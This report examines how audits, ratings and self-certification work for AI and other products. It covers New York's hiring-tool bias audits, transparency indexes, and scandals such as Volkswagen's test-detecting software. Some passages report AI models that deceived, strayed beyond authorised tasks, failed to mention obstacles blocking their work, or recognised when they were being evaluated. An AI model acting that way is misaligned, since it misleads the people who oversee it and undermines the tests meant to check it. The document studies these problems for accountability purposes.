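Once a measure decides who gets a certificate, companies will also try to score well on it. Leslie told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that if report cards were extended to health insurers, the insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were not ideal. A kitchen inspector who arrives unannounced can look behind any fridge, but the software company could train its system on a fixed set of test CVs, so assessors would need to keep writing new ones.

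Visible grades would probably help least in hiring. A diner who sees a C in a restaurant window can protect herself from illness by eating elsewhere. Few job applicants can turn down a job because of the software that ranks them, even if they see its grade. A poor fairness grade would probably matter more if a regulator treated it as a reason to inspect.

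## Observation of AI developers under audits, ratings and published commitments

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools on candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The duty falls on employers because the city has power over them but not over software companies based elsewhere. AI developers have faced weaker demands, such as questionnaires for a public ranking, and some have published their own safety standards.

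### What a New York bias audit measures

The auditor compares how candidates of different sexes and racial groups fare. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. American regulators generally treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. If the tool scores candidates instead of choosing them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

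Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure. The idea was that job seekers would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would buy fairer ones.

Suppose the retailer hires in New York. Its CV tool scores applicants, so the auditor would compare how many men and women reach the top 1,000 out of 2,000, even though the recruiters read only the top 100. An audit of the top 100 would also miss the tool's fault with employment gaps. In the earlier example, 11 of the 300 applicants with gaps reached the top 100, along with 89 of the other 1,700. Even if half of all applicants are women and all 300 applicants with gaps are women, about 48 women and 52 men would reach the top 100. The retailer could then publish a favourable impact ratio of 0.91.

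### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates about the tools. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published a report. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to warehouses or restaurants.

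We also can't tell from them how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes their hiring. The retailer rejects 1,900 people on the ranking alone, so the law applies. A competitor could use the same tool, conclude that its recruiters give more weight to experience, and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool is exempt.

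Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The law changed that employer's conduct, though nobody knows whether its New York applicants got fairer treatment as a result.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8. They cannot prove that employers withhold bad results, but they would expect this pattern if employers did.

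Employers have a reason to withhold the bias audits that Local Law 144 requires. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff, so a lawyer might reasonably advise the employer to risk the fine. In the earlier calculation of when safety work is worthwhile, doing the work reduced a company's risk of exposure, but an employer with a biased tool increases that risk by commissioning and publishing an audit.

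### What the published audits reveal

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They calculated that 53% of these audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which seems to conflict with nine low ratios out of 386. Much of the difference may come from counting audits rather than individual ratios. The reports that Wright and colleagues studied contained about 30 ratios each. If 2% of ratios are low and are scattered at random, about half of all reports that size will include at least one.

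Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 28% of the ratios are below 0.8 if the unknown applicants resemble the known ones. In the worst case, where all the unknown applicants belong to the group in question, 70% could be below 0.8.

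The law lets auditors use test data when there is too little real data. One auditor gave invented applicants random scores, so its audit did not test how the AI system scores people. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so the retailer could publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

Some companies made large claims on this basis. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

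The audits did not clearly show whether tools improve once employers have to publish results. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could match 13 of them with a report from 2024. But it was unclear from the reports whether the vendor had changed the tool between them, so a better ratio might mean a better tool or just different applicants. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to cover the same period as the 2023 ones. Employers and auditors also tended to post the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one.

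### Enforcement from 2023 to 2026

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of which never reached the department that enforces the law. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that carries out bias audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement.

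The 32 companies in the review came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit. The review could not include employers that had published nothing, so they were less likely to face the city's scrutiny than employers that had published a flawed report.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why it gets so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, citing limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is an example, in a public agency, of the detachment loop from the formal models. Few complaints arrive when the hotline loses most of them and applicants may not know that a tool ranked them, and the low number then seems to justify not looking for violations.

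The department has since become more active overall. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff, a new research division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. It isn't clear how much of this activity will go towards enforcing Local Law 144. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still described enforcement as quiet, and warned employers not to take that as a sign of low risk.

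Cunningham and Witt also describe a Connecticut law that borrows from New York's but doesn't require audits. From October 2027, employers in Connecticut will have to tell applicants about such tools. If someone alleges discrimination, a court may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. The law may therefore give employers an incentive to test their tools that New York's does not, because the results could help them in court. However, applicants may never see those results.

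### Scoring developers on what they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies base their products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on its disclosure of 100 items of information, such as how much computing power it used for training and how it tested for risks. The figures in the table come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

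| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | What the companies had already published | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' own searches for six | 41 | 95 |

The index clearly changed what companies disclosed in 2024. On average, they released new information on 16.6 of the 100 items, and every company that was scored in both years released some. They would probably not have disclosed this information in the researchers' format unprompted. But some answers were easy to give. Several companies, for example, gained points by explaining that they did not use human labour to create training data.

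The 2025 average is not comparable with the 2024 average, because the researchers replaced many of the items and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But six companies that appeared in both years lost between 2 and 37 points each, and Meta and Mistral accounted for 66 of the 93 points lost. The new items may explain part of the decline, though they cannot explain why AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

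Companies also score considerably higher when they prepare their own reports, and in 2025 the researchers had to gather Mistral's information themselves. Some of Mistral's 37-point drop may therefore reflect a loss of interest in the index rather than a new policy of secrecy.

The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before buying than consumers do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than others, but this could easily be a selection effect.

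A high disclosure score is not evidence of good conduct, since a company that reveals enormous water use gets the same point as one that reveals modest use. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. This gap bears directly on certification, because without that information outsiders cannot tell whether a good test result reflects ability or memorized answers.

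### Applying a certification catalogue to a real system

In a small Austrian project, described in *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) assessed software that reads emotions in the faces of visitors to an art installation and changes the film they are watching. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which covers six aspects of trustworthy AI, including reliability and fairness. They concluded that the software's reliability could be certified after better testing and documentation, but that its fairness could not, because nobody had defined which groups to compare or how. The assessment led to no changes because the software no longer had any developers.

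In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) then rebuilt the software and tried to fix it. Their copy of the original chose the right one of four emotions 54% of the time, but testing showed that it gave its chosen answer a probability of only about 27%, when a blind guess would deserve 25%. The improved version was right 68% of the time, and Autischer and colleagues judged that it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They did not assess the other four aspects.

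The catalogue can explain only part of the 14-point gain. The improved software has more than 170 times as many adjustable parameters, which would probably have raised accuracy whatever the reason for adding them. The test images also changed, with a third collection added and half of the "calm" faces removed, so the two accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

The catalogue made a clearer difference to what the researchers knew. Because it covered fairness, they labelled their images by race, sex and age, and found that the improved software was right only 46% of the time for people aged 70 and over. They did not correct this, partly because they could find no more training images and partly because older people were not the installation's main audience. The software still passed, and someone who saw only that result would not learn that it is less accurate for older people than for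 nearly everyone else.

The software's confidence rose from 27% to 79%, which Autischer and colleagues count as an improvement. But if the 79% covers all its answers, the software is now about ten points too confident, since only 68% of them are right.

The people who built the system also assessed it, as under the AI Act's internal control procedure. But they had nothing to sell and were looking for problems to write about. A company with a launch date to meet might answer the same questions less thoroughly.

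### A release that OpenAI called off

Published safety standards are promises about future conduct, so we can check whether a company keeps them when doing so is inconvenient. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

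This suggests that a stated standard can bind the company that wrote it, even when a launch is only weeks away. But OpenAI might have held the model back without any standard. Customers would soon notice an assistant that deceived them and did things they had not authorised, so releasing it could have been bad for business. The decision would be stronger evidence if customers could not see the fault, as with the CV tool's treatment of employment gaps.

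OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's announcement from that month, reports that the model scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. So the standard may have stopped OpenAI from releasing a worse model without leading it to build a much better one. OpenAI also wrote the standard and ran these tests, and outsiders have no list of the times a model narrowly passed.

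### A claim that was probably right for the wrong reasons

Anthropic claimed in its Risk Report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

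The reason matters because it determines how long the claim will stay true. Suppose the software company declares that its CV tool poses little risk to the job market. This is true while one retailer uses the tool. If 500 employers adopt it, the tool could rank people with employment gaps at the bottom for every job, even though it hasn't changed since the company made the claim. Anthropic's claim has the same weakness, since its models are becoming more capable. Readers who took it as proof of good safeguards would be right about July 2026 but would have little reason to expect the same in July 2027.

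METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied on the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring more than METR did.

Outside reviewers need this kind of access, but companies often refuse it to protect trade secrets or users' privacy. Some researchers hope to solve this with cryptographic and statistical methods that verify a specific claim without revealing everything behind it. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that the existing methods rest on faulty assumptions, which leave loopholes for dishonest developers and can lead people to trust the process too much. For example, a company could give a sound proof that it ran a monitoring program on every conversation, even if the program caught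 almost nothing.

### Legal action over safety claims

A company that calls its product safe also gives regulators a claim to test. The Federal Trade Commission's case against TRUSTe, for instance, concerned a false claim about yearly checks. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not mean either company has broken the law.

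On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

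If the states win, false safety claims will become more expensive, and in the earlier calculation a larger loss makes safety work more worthwhile. But a company can also reduce its risk by claiming less. If its website says a chatbot is safe for teenagers, it can test the chatbot on the problems teenagers bring to it or delete the sentence, which is much cheaper. A provider of a high-risk system cannot avoid making a claim in the EU, because it may not sell the system there without a declaration of conformity.

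Anthropic has said that the commission's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Such changes would be direct evidence that legal exposure affects the systems themselves, but so far Anthropic has only warned that they could happen.

### The missing before-and-after data

None of this evidence compares a commercial AI system before and after it obtained a mark. The matched New York reports come closest, but nobody can tell whether the tools in them changed. The Austrian project compared two versions of a system, but the researchers built both, tested them on different images, and had no similar system without the catalogue to compare them with.

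For the CV tool, a proper comparison would start before the company began preparing its declaration. Researchers would keep a copy of the tool from that time, then run the same hidden set of CVs through it and through the version the company signed for. They would need about 3,200 suitable applicants per version to reliably distinguish a wrongful rejection rate of 10% from one of 8%, or fewer if they used the same applicants for both. They would also need a comparison group of similar tools from companies that were not preparing a declaration.

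The AI Act may unintentionally create a comparison group, because it exempts recruitment tools already on sale when its rules start to apply. Researchers could compare these exempt tools with tools declared compliant over time. The two groups would not be perfectly matched, since some companies may launch early to qualify for the exemption. If the declared tools improved faster, part of the difference might come from companies that held back design changes to keep their exemption. Researchers would also have to save baseline versions of the tools soon, while the companies still have them.

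## Case reports: marks that stayed credible while the product got worse

When a mark fails badly, courts, regulators and journalists sometimes reconstruct what happened. The cases involving mortgage securities, breast implants and diesel cars are well documented. In 2026 a start-up that helps technology companies obtain compliance reports faced accusations of fraud, which it denies.

Scandals are a biased sample, because few people write about a mark that did its job and nobody can write about one that is failing unnoticed. The same few stories may reach the newspapers whether four marks in 10,000 fail badly or 400 do. These cases can therefore show how a mark stays credible while the product gets worse, but not how often this happens. They also over-represent failures that leave evidence, such as a ruptured implant or an unpaid mortgage. The CV tool leaves no such evidence when it ranks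 a good applicant 1,400th.

### Mortgage securities built to earn a grade

A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, many institutional investors could buy only, or mainly, securities with good grades, and bank regulators used the grades to help decide how much capital a bank needed. In practice, a rating worked much like a compliance mark, although the agencies insisted it was just an opinion. The banks that built the securities chose and paid the agencies, as websites paid TRUSTe.

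Many of these securities paid investors from the repayments on thousands of home loans to "subprime" borrowers, people with poor credit records. Banks divided the payments into slices. The lowest slice took the first losses, so the top slice could earn the highest grade, AAA, even if many of the loans were risky. Analysts could not judge such complicated packages from experience, so the agencies used mathematical models. They published the models as software that banks could download, so a bank could learn what grade a package would get before submitting it.

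MacKenzie and Bamford describe how banks used this. Risky borrowers pay more interest, so a package of risky loans was worth more, as long as it kept its grades. Staff kept changing the loans and rerunning the software until they had the highest-paying package that still passed. Two people told MacKenzie that they had helped build systems to automate the search.

To see why this was so damaging, suppose the model predicts that 5% of the loans in each of two groups will default. Borrowers in one group pay 7% interest and borrowers in the other pay 9%, because lenders know something the model leaves out, for example that nobody checked the second group's incomes. The true default rates are 5% and 15%. Both groups get the same grade, so the bank always picks the second, which pays more. By looking for the highest interest at a given grade, the bank finds the loans whose risk the model most underestimates.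 Options traders also searched for gaps between a model and the market, but their trades narrowed the gaps, whereas the banks packaged the mispriced loans into securities and sold them.

The mix of grades stayed roughly the same over the years while the loans behind them got worse. MacKenzie and Bamford found that subprime securities defaulted at around a hundred times the rates that the agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006. They argue that the assumptions were reasonable given past experience, but that banks used them to build securities that proved them wrong, which makes this a case of counterperformativity. The comparison does not show how much of the gap came from gaming, because falling house prices would have hurt honestly built securities too.

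Lenders and banks handled the loans and could have noticed the decline, but they were making money from it. Investors could in principle have read the loan files, but grades were meant to save them from reading several thousand mortgages. Some did look and bet against the securities. Most investors lost trust only when the housing bubble burst and borrowers stopped paying, and by then the losses were large enough to bankrupt major financial institutions.

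### Thirteen inspections of an implant maker

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE marking, which indicated that they met the EU's requirements for medical devices. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland as the notified body for its conformity assessment (Taylor Wessing, 2017). PIP told TÜV that it used an approved silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. From late 2002, according to the French courts, it also used an unauthorised gel.

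TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. The newspaper puts sales of implants with defective gel at nearly a million.

How much 13 clean inspections show about a maker's honesty depends on how likely each one was to catch a cheat. Suppose an announced visit has a 5% chance of exposing a maker who hides the wrong gel beforehand. A maker who cheats the whole time will pass all 13 visits about half the time. If each visit had a 50% chance of exposing him, he would pass them all about once in 8,000 attempts.

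Patients could not see what was inside their implants, and a surgeon who removed a ruptured one could not easily tell who had made the gel. The best clue was in PIP's accounts. To use invented figures, a factory that makes 100,000 implants of 300 grams each needs about 30 tonnes of gel, so if its books show that it bought only five, the rest came from somewhere else. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), noted that the accounts open to the auditors showed too few purchases of approved gel for PIP's output, and none in 2004. The Aix-en-Provence Cour d'appel (2021) had concluded that comparing purchases with output would have made unannounced inspections necessary, and that these would have exposed the hidden gel.

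The courts took years to settle whether TÜV had a duty to make the comparison. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that TÜV's role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. It also cites a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that notified bodies have no general duty to inspect without warning, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. But under the same ruling, a notified body with evidence that a device may not comply must take all necessary steps to meet its obligations.

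The French cases therefore depended on what TÜV should have noticed, and when. A court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this, and the Cour de cassation annulled the reversal in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) interprets the 2018 decision as treating the failure to review the raw material records as a fault. In 2021 the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in a case brought by 2,700 women, according to The Irish Times' *French court orders damages for thousands of victims of faulty breast implants*.

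In May 2023 the Cour de cassation ruled that one appeal court had dated TÜV's responsibility too late and another too early. The first had held that TÜV had no duty to make unannounced visits before September 2006, although the missing gel purchases had justified one earlier. The second had blamed TÜV for every CE marking since April 2001. The Cour de cassation (2023) found this contradictory, because the same appeal court had dated the fraud to late 2002 and thought TÜV should have spotted the mismatch at an audit in November 2004.

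Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that the rulings definitively confirmed TÜV's liability, while TÜV emphasises that the court annulled all or part of the earlier judgments and sent the case to Lyon, and that the criminal courts had found TÜV to be a victim of PIP's fraud. These accounts are partly compatible, because a certifier can be both deceived and careless. The dates affect which implants got through because of its carelessness.

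Trust in PIP's mark ended in 2010, when an inspection by the French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud, according to the medical journal Prescrire. TÜV then suspended PIP's certificates. By 2018 more than 18,000 women in France had had their implants removed.

Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, reported that the case also heavily influenced the revision of the EU's medical device rules. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to makers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and test samples. The AI Act's internal control procedure has no equivalent requirement.

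### Volkswagen's laboratory results

Diesel carmakers tested their cars' emissions, whereas TÜV did not test PIP's implants. In the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a new model. To get one, it runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed, published pattern of speeds, and measures the exhaust emissions.

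Volkswagen advertised its cars as "clean diesel", and they passed US emissions tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected when a car was being tested. The software monitored steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Cars are tested on rollers, so their wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

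The certificate was based on real measurements, but only of how the car ran in the laboratory. The car would have passed however many times an inspector repeated the test. Unlike PIP's implants, these cars did not get worse after certification, because the software was in them from the start.

Drivers could not notice the excess emissions, since nitrogen oxides are mostly invisible and the cars drove well. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The council expected to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests at California's regulator.

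The university published its results in May 2014, but trust in the cars lasted another 16 months. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted cheating only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. It said about 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

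### The accusations against Delve

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how well a company protects the data it handles. Large customers often insist on one, so a software start-up without one can lose sales. Delve, founded in 2023, sold software that was supposed to use AI agents to gather the evidence for these reports and get clients through the process in days instead of weeks or months. Investors valued Delve at $300 million.

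On 18 March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve of faking compliance. According to *The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's report for the business magazine Inc., the writer alleged that Delve produced identical audit reports, invented evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and relied on overseas firms that approved reports without proper checks. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the writer as a former client and adds that clients handling health data might have wrongly believed they were complying with federal law.

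Delve denies this. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company does not issue audit reports, because independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the reports. It says the wording is similar because many clients adopt the same standard sets of controls, and that the pre-filled minutes are templates for clients to edit. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign. He also wrote that in its rush to grow, the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", but he did not concede that anyone had fabricated evidence. Delve removed some auditors from its network, stopped automation that touched the audit process and offered active customers free new audits.

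The experience of one client, the dictation software company Wispr Flow, shows why a bad audit is hard to interpret. After the accusations, its chief technology officer said an internal review had found gaps "between policy and implementation". The company later announced in *Our path to a new, independent audit* that its security controls had been independently rechecked and were fully working. It accused its former vendor of cutting corners on verification. If that is right, Wispr Flow had working controls and a report that was poor evidence of them. Its customers could not have told it apart from a company with the same report and no controls.

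A fabricated report may look genuine when read on its own. Suspicion of Delve grew in December 2025, when an anonymous email gave clients a spreadsheet that allegedly linked to hundreds of reports, so people could compare them. Guidance for the reviewers who check American accounting firms now relies on the same kind of comparison. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which does not mention Delve, warns that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers who suspect a problem may pick about five and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures.

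As Delve argues, shared wording proves little, since two companies that use the same password rules may describe them in the same words. Identical test results would be harder to explain. If a firm of 12 people and a firm of 400 both had 25 laptops checked with no faults found, a reviewer should ask to see the list of laptops.

Trust in Delve collapsed within weeks because of accusations that the company disputes. Several clients left, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed it from its directory. Volkswagen's customers, by contrast, kept trusting the company for more than a year after engineers published measurements. How quickly people lose trust in a mark is therefore a poor guide to how strong the evidence against it is.

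### How the same things could happen with AI

All of these mechanisms could affect an AI system, and each would get past a different kind of check.

| Mechanism | What it could look like with the CV tool | What would still look fine | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising to the test | Engineers adjust the tool until it passes the published fairness measures, but it still marks down employment gaps | The published measures | New tests that the company has not seen |
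| Checking paper instead of the product | A written procedure has a recruiter review every rejection, but nobody does so | The procedure | Comparing the procedure with working hours and logs |
| Behaving differently under test | The tool ranks artificial CVs fairly and real ones unfairly | The same test, however often someone repeats it | Measuring the tool in ordinary use |
| Fabrication | A consultant supplies results for a bias test that nobody ran | One report read on its own | Rerunning the test, or comparing several clients' reports |

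AI developers can easily optimise to the test without bad intentions, because they train models by automated search, much as the banks searched for loans. Suppose engineers build 20 versions of the CV tool that each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. They try each version on the same 500 CVs and keep the one that does best. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best one will typically show an error rate of about 7.5%, by luck. On 500 new CVs, its error rate would be about 10% again.

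The main risk with management certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 is that auditors check only the paperwork, but they can use the method that would have caught PIP. If the company or the retailer declares that a recruiter spends three minutes on each of the 1,900 CVs outside the top 100, the work should take 95 hours. An auditor who finds four hours on the timesheets doesn't need to understand the software to know that something is wrong. The method works only for claims that imply a quantity, and only if the records haven't been falsified. A company can alter its own logs more easily than a supplier's invoices.

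Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected tests, whereas a language model might learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. A model that can recognise a test may behave equally well outside it, but its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

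The equivalent of a road test would be to measure the CV tool while the retailer is using it. An assessor could take real applications from the previous year, with the applicants' permission, add or remove an employment gap, and send them through the retailer's account among the ordinary ones. This would be slower than running thousands of artificial CVs overnight, and the retailer would have to make sure that nobody sent interview invitations in response to the altered applications.

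Fabrication may be the hardest problem for outsiders to detect. Anyone will be able to compare declarations of conformity in the EU's public database, but a bias test copied from another provider would appear only in the technical documentation. To spot the copying, a market surveillance authority would have to request files from several providers and compare them.
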